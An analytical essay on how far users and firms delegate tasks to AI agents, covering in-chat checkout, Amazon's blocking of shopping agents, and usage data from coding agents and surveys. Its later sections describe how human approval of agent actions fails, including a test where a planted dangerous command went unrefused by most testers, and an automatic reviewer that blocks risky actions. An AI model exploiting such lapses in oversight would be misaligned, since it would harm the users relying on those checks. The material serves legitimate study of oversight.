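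Other hazards don't depend on who owns the agent. A firm that runs its own still can't give it complete instructions, may still have a model with hidden faults, and bears the whole loss from its errors. A profession's rules may also hold a named person responsible, whoever owns the software. These hazards favour using a person instead of an agent, though often for only one step of the task, such as confirming the account number or signing the opinion.

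Some arrangements fall between renting and owning. A firm can rent the model but keep the memory, the rules and the records of past corrections in its own files. This removes much of the risk of hold-up at little cost, though the supplier still sees whatever the agent works on. Few policyholders will want to run an AI model at home, but any of them can keep a page of notes on what they want from an insurer and give it to whichever agent they use next year.

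## Why suppliers of advice extend into carrying it out

A company that gives advice may want to carry it out too, even when its users would gain little from letting it. Economists have several explanations for this kind of forward integration. Shopping is a good case for testing whether they apply to AI, because AI companies have tried since 2025 to complete purchases as well as recommend products.

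### What a supplier gains from the last step

A supplier can charge for a result more easily than for advice. The policyholder can't judge a recommendation before she hears it, and afterwards she has little reason to pay. Suppose good advice would save her $100, bad advice would save her nothing, and half of all advisers are good. If she can't tell which ones are good, she will pay at most $50, so a good adviser whose work costs $60 goes out of business. An adviser that also buys the policy for her can see how much she saved and keep $70 of it. The good adviser then covers its costs, she gains $30, and a bad adviser earns nothing.

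AI companies have a version of this problem. When OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, the chatbot had 700 million weekly users, and many of them paid nothing, according to Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI charged merchants a small fee on each completed purchase, whether or not it was a good purchase for the buyer. But a company can also earn fees without handling the payment, as comparison sites do when they send a buyer to an insurer through a link. The difficulty of selling advice therefore explains why an AI company would charge by the sale, but not why it would run the checkout.

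Shahidi and colleagues doubt that AI agents can charge as much as human ones. Human agents often take a percentage of the sale, and they can earn a lot when they bargain against another human agent, partly because the best are scarce. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so competition should push its price down, unless better results need much more computing. AI agents may be free, with advertisers paying for them, or come bundled with phones or delivery.

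A supplier that carries out its advice also learns what worked. A chatbot that only recommends a kettle may never learn whether the user bought it. *Going Headless?* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) lists what a company can observe when people work through its agent: which outside services the agent uses, where tasks fail, and which results users accept or revise. The company can use this knowledge to improve its own product or replace those services. It gains much of the knowledge even under contracts that forbid training a model on customers' data. Hydari and Muzaffar don't measure how much the knowledge is worth. In shopping, some of the most useful information comes after payment, when the buyer returns the kettle or recommends it to a friend, and the retailer usually learns of a return before the agent's supplier does.

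A single seller can also avoid adding two mark-ups to the same service. Suppose one company sells insurance recommendations to a second, which uses them to sell completed renewals. Neither has a rival, and the only running cost is what the second company pays for recommendations. At a price of P dollars, (100 − P) thousand people buy a renewal. If each recommendation costs the second company w dollars, its most profitable price is (100 + w)/2 dollars. Knowing this, the first company makes the most profit by charging $50 per recommendation.

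| | Two companies | One company |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a finished renewal | $75 | $50 |
| Buyers | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Total profit | $1.875 million | $2.5 million |

The merged company earns more and its customers pay less because, before the merger, the second company raised its price without counting the sales the first would lose. But the gain depends on both companies having market power. If many companies competed to sell finished renewals, they would add no mark-up, and the price would be $50 without a merger. Chatbots give a lot of shopping advice free and online shops compete with one another, so double mark-ups probably explain little about in-chat checkout.

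The company that handles the last step also keeps the customer's payment details and purchase history, which makes her more likely to come back and, as with any specific investment, easier to hold up. Hydari and Muzaffar use the economist David Teece's theory to explain why companies want to handle this step. When rivals can easily copy an invention, the profit tends to go to whoever controls the other things that customers need with it. EMI developed the CT scanner, but General Electric and Siemens were better placed to make it, sell it to hospitals and service it. Chatbots can easily match each other's shopping advice, so an AI company has a reason to acquire something that is harder to copy. However, a payment page is also fairly easy to copy, and retailers already control the harder parts, which are stock, delivery and returns.

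### OpenAI's attempt to sell inside ChatGPT

Instant Checkout opened in September 2025 with sellers on Etsy, and OpenAI said it would soon add more than a million Shopify merchants. In March 2026, Shopify's president told investors that only about a dozen of its merchants were selling through AI tools, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout from November 2025. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that shoppers in ChatGPT completed purchases at about a third of the rate of those who clicked through to Walmart's site.

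OpenAI dropped the feature in March 2026. In a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI's plans to make ChatGPT more like Amazon aren't going so well*, the company said the first version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". Merchants would use their own checkouts instead, and OpenAI would focus on helping people find products. Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026) cites a report by the news site The Information, whose source said OpenAI's staff had realized people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

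OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of buyers. The claim that "very few users" completed a purchase, repeated in Value Added Resource's *OpenAI Hits Pause on “Buy in ChatGPT”*, comes from unnamed sources cited by The Information. Walmart's figure is the best measurement available, but it comes from a comparison rather than an experiment. People who clicked through to Walmart's site may already have been keener to buy, and the site offered a larger range.

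Instant Checkout's failure is only weak evidence that people don't want an AI to shop for them. Few merchants took part, so there was little to buy, and the feature saved users very little work. They still had to describe what they wanted, compare the options, choose one and confirm the order, and Walmart's site already had its regular customers' cards and addresses. An agent that searched forty shops and handled returns would save much more time, but Instant Checkout didn't test whether people would want one.

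Retailers have since tried different arrangements. Walmart put its shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, and customers who use it there pay through Walmart's system. Gap instead adopted in-chat checkout, according to Axios' *Retailers split on AI checkout options amid mixed results* (2026). OpenAI's new tools for businesses, announced in November 2026, are meant to help users discover companies and products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026).

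In the same week, however, OpenAI returned to payments with ChatGPT Wallet, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet to Let AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) explains that the user enters a card once and then approves each purchase. The wallet works through OpenAI's Dots agents, which help choose the product as well as pay for it. The user therefore delegates more of the task than with Instant Checkout, but still takes the last step. Slashdot's *ChatGPT's New Wallet Lets AI Agents Shop For You* (2026) notes that OpenAI is first offering the wallet to a limited number of US Pro subscribers. It is too early to know whether people will use it.

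Launches like these show only that suppliers expect to gain, though they are often taken as proof that users want to hand over the step. Fees, data and customer ties are all reasons to launch before anybody has asked for the product. In the autumn of 2025, Etsy, Shopify and Walmart had all signed up for in-chat buying, so a count of announcements would have suggested that it was taking off. Popularity can also mislead. Muse, an AI agent from Meta, reached first place in Apple's app ranking ten days after its launch in September 2026, but PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026) points out that persuading shoppers to give an agent their passwords, inbox and payment method will be harder. Better evidence of demand would be the share of users who complete a purchase and then make another.

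### The prediction that products will come apart

Two papers from 2026 seem to predict the opposite, that agents will break up integrated products. A company goes *headless* when it drops its own user interface and sells its expertise as a service that other companies' agents use.

Hydari and Muzaffar, following Coase, argue that customers have bought specialized software as a package because assembling the parts themselves would have cost more. Suppose a law office pays $1,000 a month for a package. Separate services would cost $600 a month, but staff would also spend 15 hours moving material between them, at $40 an hour, which brings the total to $1,200. If an agent cuts the 15 hours to 3, the total falls to $720 and the office gives up the package.

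*The Headless Firm* adds a reason to expect larger savings where more services are involved. Connecting each of 20 services directly to every other means maintaining 190 connections, but 20 are enough if all the services use one protocol, a shared set of rules for exchanging requests. This advantage lasts only if the cost of checking a task rises more slowly than the number of services that worked on it. The paper also predicts that products will be split up mainly in fields where knowledge changes fast and customers can move their records cheaply. It presents a model rather than data, and it was written by two founders of a company that builds infrastructure for such businesses.

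Hydari and Muzaffar consider responsibility as important as the cost of assembly. If the lawyer who signs the office's opinions has to spend four more hours a month, at $100 an hour, tracing which service produced each conclusion, the cost of the separate services rises by $400 to $1,120, and the package is cheaper again.

| | Favours separate services | Favours one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Checking | Quick, however many services took part | Slow, because someone has to trace each service's work |
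| Responsibility | Passes to the service that did the work | Stays with one firm, which needs the full record |
| Connections | Every service uses the same open protocol | One company controls access |
| Customer's records | Cheap to move | Tied to one system |

This prediction is compatible with forward integration, because the two concern different boundaries. A user may deal with one agent for everything from advice to payment, while that agent buys the work from a dozen specialists. Hydari and Muzaffar expect power to shift to the company that runs the agent. That company can build its own version of a specialist's service or have the agent try a competitor first, even if the protocol is open. It can also withdraw access. In 2023, for example, OpenAI featured the software company Wolfram in its plugin programme, and it later decided on its own to close the programme.

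In shopping, the conditions conflict. A buyer can quickly check whether the right kettle has arrived, and anyone can use the checkout protocol OpenAI published. Both favour separate services. But the retailer has to deal with wrong deliveries and holds the customer's account, which favours leaving the sale with the retailer. Walmart began with the sale and now also gives advice through its assistant, Sparky, so a company that does both need not have started as the adviser.

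### Amazon's refusal to admit other companies' agents

An agent can't buy from a shop that refuses to deal with it. Amazon told the chief executive of Perplexity, an AI company, that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. In 2025 Perplexity still released Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Comet didn't send the signal that would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against computer hacking, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district judge in California ordered Perplexity to stop, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, suspended the order while it considered the case.

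On 4 August the appeals court overturned the order. As Judge Smith explained in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's computers and receives instructions for its next step. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. The hacking law applies to "whoever" gains access to a computer without permission, and the court held that on these facts the user was the one who gained access, with the assistant as her tool. It added that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges. In make-or-buy terms, the court treated the purchase as something the user makes herself, with the help of software, rather than something Perplexity does for her.

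The ruling leaves open whether Perplexity could be liable for its assistant's actions under other laws, or under the hacking law if it exercised more control. In a footnote, the court says that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and Amazon turned to contract law.

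On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse and notified shoppers that an unauthorized AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). It plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. No ruling on the complaint appears to have followed by early December, so Perplexity has won on the hacking claim for now, and the contract claim remains open.

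A refusal like Amazon's is a private friction, because the shop, not the law, makes the shopper search, choose and pay without the agent she would have used. A regulator who did the same might have to justify the burden on shoppers, whereas a shop need only consider its own profit.

Amazon says it is protecting customers. It objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. In the Perplexity case, Amazon also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method. The appeals court found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The complaint that agents hide their identity is stronger, because a shop that can't recognize an agent will have trouble tracing the cause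 of a mistaken order.

Refusing agents also protects Amazon's income. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity says that its product undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling, and that Amazon's lawsuit is an attempt to suppress a competitor. Amazon complains that agents bypass the personalized parts of its shopping pages. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship.

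In an invented example, 100 people want to send an agent to a shop that earns $5 on each sale, plus $2 from advertisements and extras when the customer buys in person. If the shop admits the agents and they all buy, it earns $500. If it refuses them, it earns more as long as at least 72 of the 100 people buy in person, at $7 each. If the agents would compare prices and only 80 would buy from this shop, 58 in-person buyers would be enough. A shop with loyal customers can therefore gain by refusing agents, while one that few people would visit in person should admit them. This may be why Amazon blocks agents while Shopify helps its merchants sell through AI chats.

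The friction doesn't necessarily keep a person in charge of the purchase, because Amazon has offered its own AI agents since 2025. A shopper who wants to hand over the work may use Amazon's agent instead of Perplexity's. Shahidi and colleagues, one of whom works at Amazon, compare a shop's own agent to the shoes at a bowling alley, and contrast it with an agent that customers bring themselves. The shop's agent is easy to use and has better access to the shop's data, but it may steer customers toward what the shop wants to sell. Shahidi says in LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets* that either kind could prevail, depending on what access companies grant and what access regulators protect.

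### Customers who don't pay attention

Many firms earn money from customers' inattention, so customers have a reason to want agents and those firms have a reason to resist them. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, made this point in an October 2026 note that Cowen (2026) published as *The economics of agents*. One of his examples is the insurance that travel sites offer at the end of a booking, which typically costs much more than an ordinary policy. A tired customer may accept it, but an agent can quickly compare the price and decline. Collison has a commercial interest in agents, since Stripe developed the Instant Checkout protocol with OpenAI.

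Collison also mentions people who forget to cancel subscriptions. Suppose 100 people pay $10 a month for a service and 25 of them have forgotten about it. If their agents cancel, the company loses $250 a month and saves almost nothing, because those customers weren't using the service. To recover that revenue, it would have to charge the remaining 75 people $13.33 each a month. The forgetful customers have a strong reason to want an agent and the company has a strong reason to block it, but the attentive customers may end up worse off. He says he isn't sure who would bear the cost across the whole economy.

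Sellers may also respond by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to reduce what firms earn from customers who choose badly, such as those whose phone contract doesn't suit their usage. But they warn that firms may adopt more elaborate pricing in response, and note that many economists wrongly expected the internet to eliminate price differences between shops.

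Collison's argument depends on the agent being loyal to the customer. He suspects that loyal agents will win in the market, but several of the motives for forward integration work against loyalty. A supplier that depends on sales commissions earns nothing when its agent cancels a subscription, declines extra insurance or reports that an old kettle can be repaired, while a supplier that depends on the user's monthly fee loses no income in these cases. A user should therefore find out whether the supplier's income depends on what she buys before she lets its agent shop for her.

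## Whether users and firms are in fact handing over more

Usage records and surveys are better evidence than product launches of what people hand over to AI. The records show coding agents spreading fast in 2026, while surveys of the wider workforce find that most people who use AI at work still give it only part of a task.

### The growth of coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on its user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let it act without asking in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.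 (A turn runs from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

According to Anthropic, newcomers check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. In terms of the chain model, experienced users have replaced a series of checked steps with an AI chain that they can stop partway. The reasons for interrupting only partly fit this explanation. By Claude's own classification, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17 percent occurred because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent because users wanted to take the next step themselves.

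The rise from 20 to 40 percent doesn't prove that anyone became more trusting. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025 and published its results in February 2026, so a user with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users are unusual, and may have been from the start. If 20 of 100 new users always let the agent act without asking and the other 80 never do, the rate starts at 20 percent. If 50 of those 80 then quit and everyone else stays, the rate rises to 40 percent, although nobody's habits have changed. Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session to their 750th to rule this out.

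The agent also worked for longer without stopping, but only in extreme cases. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic infers that its models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

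OpenAI's records cover a wider range of people. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, an agent OpenAI designed for programming that people now also use for documents, data and planning. All the researchers were OpenAI employees or paid contractors. Codex's weekly users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June 2026. The figures below are for periods ending around 11 June, and the last two rows cover only people who use Codex.

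| | Individual accounts | Organizations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Codex's share of the output from both products | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved workflow that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

The first two rows differ so much because a few people use Codex very heavily. On individual accounts, the average Codex user gets at least twenty times as much output from Codex as the average user gets from ChatGPT. In organizations, the average engineer gets 26.8 percent of their AI output from Codex, but Codex produces 88.3 percent of engineers' combined AI output.

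Johnston and colleagues measure output in tokens, the small units of text that a model produces, which favours agents. An agent that tries a fix, fails and tries again may produce thousands of tokens for one request, whereas a chatbot may answer an important question in a sentence. Codex users also aren't always handing over work. About 40 percent of Codex turns in June involved no external tool, so some of the shift from ChatGPT to Codex is people asking their questions in a different product.

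Codex users are making larger requests. The share of individual users who made at least one request that would have taken an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. The share who made at least one request that would have taken an hour or more rose from 35.4 to 70.2 percent. An AI classifier estimated these times from the requests of a small sample of users who had let OpenAI train on their data. It did not assess whether Codex finished the work.

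The number of people who make at least one long request also rises when people simply make more requests. If one request in a hundred is long, about 10 percent of people who make ten requests a month will make at least one long request, compared with about 26 percent of people who make thirty. But this would explain the whole increase in eight-hour requests only if requests per user had grown about fourteenfold, so people probably did begin to ask for bigger jobs.

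The growth extends beyond one supplier's customers. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish code, the share of projects with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

### Surveys that find shallow use

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, call adoption "widespread but shallow". In four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed a national sample of American workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they had used generative AI to help with. People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of the workers do. The survey measures how far AI use has spread, but it provides little evidence about delegation because it asked only about help. Someone who asked a chatbot for a better word counts the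 same as someone who had an agent write the whole report.

Google's ATLAS study found that the average worker uses AI for only 21 percent of their tasks. The study covers about 15 million interactions with Google's AI products over two weeks in April 2026. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження Google* (2026), which relays a report by Axios, fewer than 10 percent of interactions with Google's Gemini model seemed to be attempts to automate non-routine mental work. People mostly used it to research, draft, solve problems and learn. ATLAS leaves out Google's business products, where automation may be more common, because the company doesn't log how people use them.

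Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much of a task people hand over. The research institute Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026 about ten common tasks. Among people who design computer systems or software, 57 percent used AI for that work, but AI did most or all of it for only 10 percent. For each of the other nine tasks, that share was below 7 percent. People used 66 percent of AI outputs with minor edits or none, but only 6 percent with no changes.

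The "one in five" in Epoch AI's title is the 20 percent of respondents who said that AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. These respondents had already handed the task over, so in make-or-buy terms they replaced one outside party with another. Their answers therefore don't show that people are giving up steps they used to do themselves.

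The surveys are consistent with the growth of coding agents. In a sample of 1,106 people, 1 percent is eleven people, so a group that small could grow fivefold before a survey of this size measured it reliably. The surveys also don't yet measure a trend in delegation. Epoch AI began a monthly series in October 2026, but its *Polling on AI usage* (2026) warns that changes to the wording of several questions may affect comparisons with the earlier waves.

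Surveys rely on people's memory and honesty, while suppliers' records show what people typed but usually not who they are. Bick and colleagues found that not knowing who the users are matters a great deal. More than 15 percent of chats in OpenAI's data fall under "Edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4 percent of workers are in occupations that list this task. A lawyer who has ChatGPT tidy a contract is drafting a legal document, but the classifier labels the chat as editing. The ten most common tasks make up between 46 and 61 percent of use in the chat records of three AI companies, but 22 percent in the survey. The test of the chain model on occupations used such records from Anthropic, so the same problem may affect its results.

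### How products, defaults and prices affect the figures

Two figures from Anthropic are weaker evidence than they seem that companies delegate far more to AI than individuals do. Claims Journal's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that 77 percent of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface was automation, often "full task delegation". In November 2025, 52 percent of conversations with Claude were collaborative, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight*. But companies use the programming interface because they want to automate something, and they connect Claude to their own software, often with nobody present to have a conversation. Automation in this sense also includes advisory AI, such as a program that has Claude summarize every complaint for an employee to read.

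A similar problem affects OpenAI's division of ChatGPT use into "asking" and "doing". Having ChatGPT draft an email counts as "doing", even if the user sends it herself and the AI takes no action outside the chat. In a 2025 study that Johnston and colleagues cite, nearly half of all prompts were "asking" and fewer were "doing". In a week of June 2026, 21.9 percent of ChatGPT turns used an external tool, compared with 60.3 percent of Codex turns. Tool use is also an imperfect measure, because an AI that searches the web to answer a question is still only advising.

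Default settings also matter. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on most plans would no longer ask the user to approve each action. Instead, a second AI system reviews the actions and blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic planned to extend this default to most of its Claude apps at the end of October. A rise in automatic approval after such a change may therefore mean only that people kept the default.

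Choices people made against the old default are more informative. By the summer, a quarter of sessions started with permission requests switched off, and 62 percent of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Those who kept the requests approved 97 percent of them. However, users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude submitted for approval. Users seem to want to keep control over what the agent sets out to do, but to care much less about each command it runs.

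During the months that Johnston and colleagues studied, OpenAI also opened Codex to its free plan and released apps for Mac and Windows. These changes probably explain part of the growth. OpenAI's own staff can use Codex as much as they like.

Codex use differs widely between organizations, even among people in the same type of job. By March 2026, Codex produced more than 90 percent of the average OpenAI engineer's AI output, compared with 26.8 percent for the average engineer at other organizations in June. The gap is even wider for legal teams. Codex produced 1.9 percent of the average legal employee's AI output at other organizations, but more than 90 percent in almost every department at OpenAI. OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January, but it produced about 20 percent of their AI output by early April and about 75 percent within another month.

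Johnston and colleagues conclude that adoption depends on more than the model's ability, since everyone had access to much the same models. They suggest that access to files, managers' expectations, workers' skills and ways of reviewing the results also matter. That is probably right, but OpenAI's lawyers differ from other lawyers in many ways. They pay nothing, their employer ran training sessions that spring, they know the technology well, and their company makes the product. The comparison can't show which of these differences matters most, which a firm that wants to copy OpenAI would need to know.

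### Experiments

In a field experiment that Johnston and colleagues describe, Dillon and others gave workers an AI tool that helped with email, meetings and writing. The workers saved a meaningful amount of time, especially on email, but showed little sign of doing more tasks or different ones. However, this tool only assisted the workers, and an agent that could finish the tasks might have changed their work more.

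Sarkar studied agents directly on Cursor, a programming platform with built-in AI, and found, in Johnston and colleagues' summary, that software work is shifting from typing code toward delegation. Perplexity's researchers compared similar tasks that people gave to its search product and to its more autonomous product, Computer. Computer did much more of the work, finished sooner and led people to attempt a wider range of tasks. However, people chose which product to use, and matching the tasks does not account for differences between the two groups of users.

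Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. It paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The automatic reviewer blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

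Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to make automatic review the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. Users who miss that many had little real authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, even before they changed the setting, so a rise in automatic approval may overstate how much control people have handed over recently.

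### What held companies back

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people at 58 American companies that use Claude, from hedge funds to trucking firms. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety, not to represent the economy. Since all of them are customers, the study can show what slows down companies that want AI, but not why others stay away.

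Interviewees said the most valuable uses often required companies to reorganize roles around AI. Some companies built working systems and then shelved them. An article on the study in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (*AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因*, 2026) lists staff objections, an uneven division of work and a lack of supporting arrangements among the reasons. One law firm went back to its old process.

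Employees often had little to gain. Of the uses with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised the company's output, 19 percent cut its costs and only 7 percent directly helped employees, according to the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 (*A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板*, 2026). One executive found that staff wouldn't say how much time AI saved them because they wanted to keep the ten hours a week for walking their dogs. Such employees have handed over part of their jobs and have a reason to hide it. Their managers would underestimate how much they delegate, though the AI supplier's records would include it.

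Usage records can also make delegation look more successful than it is. Some interviewees complained of "Claude grenades", long AI-written documents that heavy users pass to their colleagues, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT department. A document that takes the sender a few seconds may take each reader more than ten minutes. If five people have to read it, the company loses nearly an hour in the handoff, but the person who decided to use the AI has saved time and the supplier has recorded another completed task.

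Anthropic has met a different limit, its employees' time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so they build tools to monitor the agents instead. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions at the company come from agents waiting for people.

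Gwern's argument predicts this delay. However, waiting for people accounts for 80 percent of the delays, not of the total time a job takes. If agents work for nine minutes for every minute of delay, removing all the waiting for people would make the job only 8 percent shorter. The waiting also persists in a company unusually willing to delegate, so its employees presumably still consider some of these decisions worth making.

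Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *The Economics of Intelligence*, offer a more general explanation of why AI has changed the economy so little while its abilities have grown so fast. They distinguish competence, or skill at individual tasks such as coding, from coordination, or how well AI agents work together. In a summary of the essay, Imas calls the solo agent "the wrong economic object", because the economy changes when organizations compete, and organizations depend on many parts working together. In Coase's theory, rising management costs limit the size of firms. The three expect AI to remove that limit once AI agents coordinate well enough. They also expect the effects to appear in wages before employment or market structure.

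This theory is about future thresholds, and current usage data can hardly test it because about two thirds of Codex users outside OpenAI never run two agents at once. It also deals with a different kind of coordination from the one that troubled the 58 companies. Agents that worked well together might pass work among themselves and spare colleagues some reading, but they wouldn't settle who maintains software built by an amateur or who keeps the ten hours a week that an employee saves.

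### Where people hand over tasks first

In theory, people should first hand over work in which the steps suitable for AI follow one another, results are easy to check, and mistakes are easy to undo. Software meets all three conditions. A programmer's agent can write, run and correct code without leaving the computer, automated tests catch many errors, and programmers keep earlier versions of their files. Software development accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's programming interface, while no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Software's share is somewhat inflated because coding takes many small actions, each of which Anthropic counted.

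But software would probably have come first whether or not the theory is right. Programmers build these products, hear about them early and know how to install them, and AI companies have worked especially hard on coding. Since software has all three of the features in the theory, we can't tell from its lead which of them matters. To find out, we would need to compare tasks that are easy to check but hard to undo, such as paying a bill, with tasks that are the reverse, such as drafting a legal opinion.

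Interviews with 53 of Anthropic's engineers and researchers give more direct evidence about checking. As quoted by OwnYourAI, the study found that they often gave Claude tasks that were "easily verifiable, low-stakes, or boring". The first two traits fit the theory. Boredom isn't part of it, though one could treat it as an extra burden of doing the step by hand.

Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of its agents' actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is weak evidence that people hold back the steps they can't undo. Suppose an agent renews a policyholder's car insurance, taking 124 actions to gather and compare quotes and one to pay. Only 0.8 percent of its actions are irreversible, yet the policyholder has handed over the entire task. To find out whether people keep irreversible steps for themselves, Anthropic would have to count how many of those steps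 in a task went to the agent, which it can't do while it sees each action in isolation.

People were also less involved in harder work. They were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks, such as changing one line of code, but only 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. People who worried mainly about mistakes would be more involved in the harder work. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and skipping those approvals is the saving that the chain model describes. Another explanation it offers is that the harder tasks may come from more experienced users. Claude Code partly makes up for the missing checks by stopping to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

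AI use in clerical work is hard to explain with a theory based only on time and checking. Many clerical and administrative tasks score highly on measures of what AI can do, but Bick and colleagues find that workers use AI for them less than those measures predict. The researchers suggest that these workers may have fewer technical skills and may face rules on compliance and privacy. Adoption exceeds the predictions in jobs where people have a lot of autonomy. Workers who can decide how to do a task don't need permission to give part of it to an AI, and they are more likely to benefit from the time they save.

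### Inferring demand from usage

Unless people would otherwise have done the steps themselves, more use of agents is not evidence that they want to hand steps over. Often they would not have done them. In a survey of Anthropic's staff, 27 percent of the work they did with Claude, such as optional tools and exploratory projects, was work nobody would have done without it. Agents can therefore take on a great deal of work while people go on doing everything they did before. In other cases agents replace other people, as they did for the fifth of workers in Epoch AI's survey and for nine of the 58 companies, which had cut back on outsourcing in fields such as software, customer service and law.

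The remaining evidence is fairly thin once new work and work that somebody else used to do are excluded. The same Anthropic employees used Claude in 60 percent of their work, but most said they could "fully delegate" only between 0 and 20 percent of it. The survey predates the 2026 surge in agent use, so the figure is probably higher now. Full delegation is also a demanding standard, since an employee who glances at the final result hasn't fully delegated the task, even if an AI chain did every step.

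The usage data indicate that where access is cheap, the work is digital and the employer encourages it, people in many occupations, not just programmers, have moved most of their AI use to agents within months. The data don't show that a policyholder wants an AI agent to sign for her, because most of the people in these records delegate work on files they can correct, inside companies that accept responsibility for the result.

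Anthropic's change of default could provide a better test. Customers on its Enterprise plan kept the old default after 14 August, while those on its Team plan got the new one. If the two groups had followed parallel trends before then, any later divergence would show the effect of the setting. Trust would be easier to see in the choices of people who had tried both settings, particularly those who went back to approving actions themselves after the agent made an expensive mistake.

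## Telling which frictions will last and which a regulator can hold

Programmers could hand over work to AI quickly partly because they faced so few frictions. People in other fields face more. Some are technical, such as the AI making mistakes or lacking information that the person has. Some are private, such as a shop that blocks agents, an insurer that won't cover their errors or a contract that forbids their use. Others are legal, such as licences, required signatures and decisions that the law reserves for a person.

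We can estimate how long a friction will last by asking whether it shrinks as AI improves, whether the parties can agree to waive it, and whether a rival or another country can avoid it. Whether it is worth keeping depends more on whether having a person check ever changes the outcome.

| Friction | Shrinks as AI improves? | Can the parties waive it? | Can others escape it? | Does a person's check change the outcome? |
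|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI makes mistakes (technical) | Yes | Yes, by accepting the risk | Only with better AI | Often, while mistakes are common and easy to see |
| The AI lacks context (technical) | Partly | Yes, by supplying it | Yes, by supplying it | Yes, if the person has the context |
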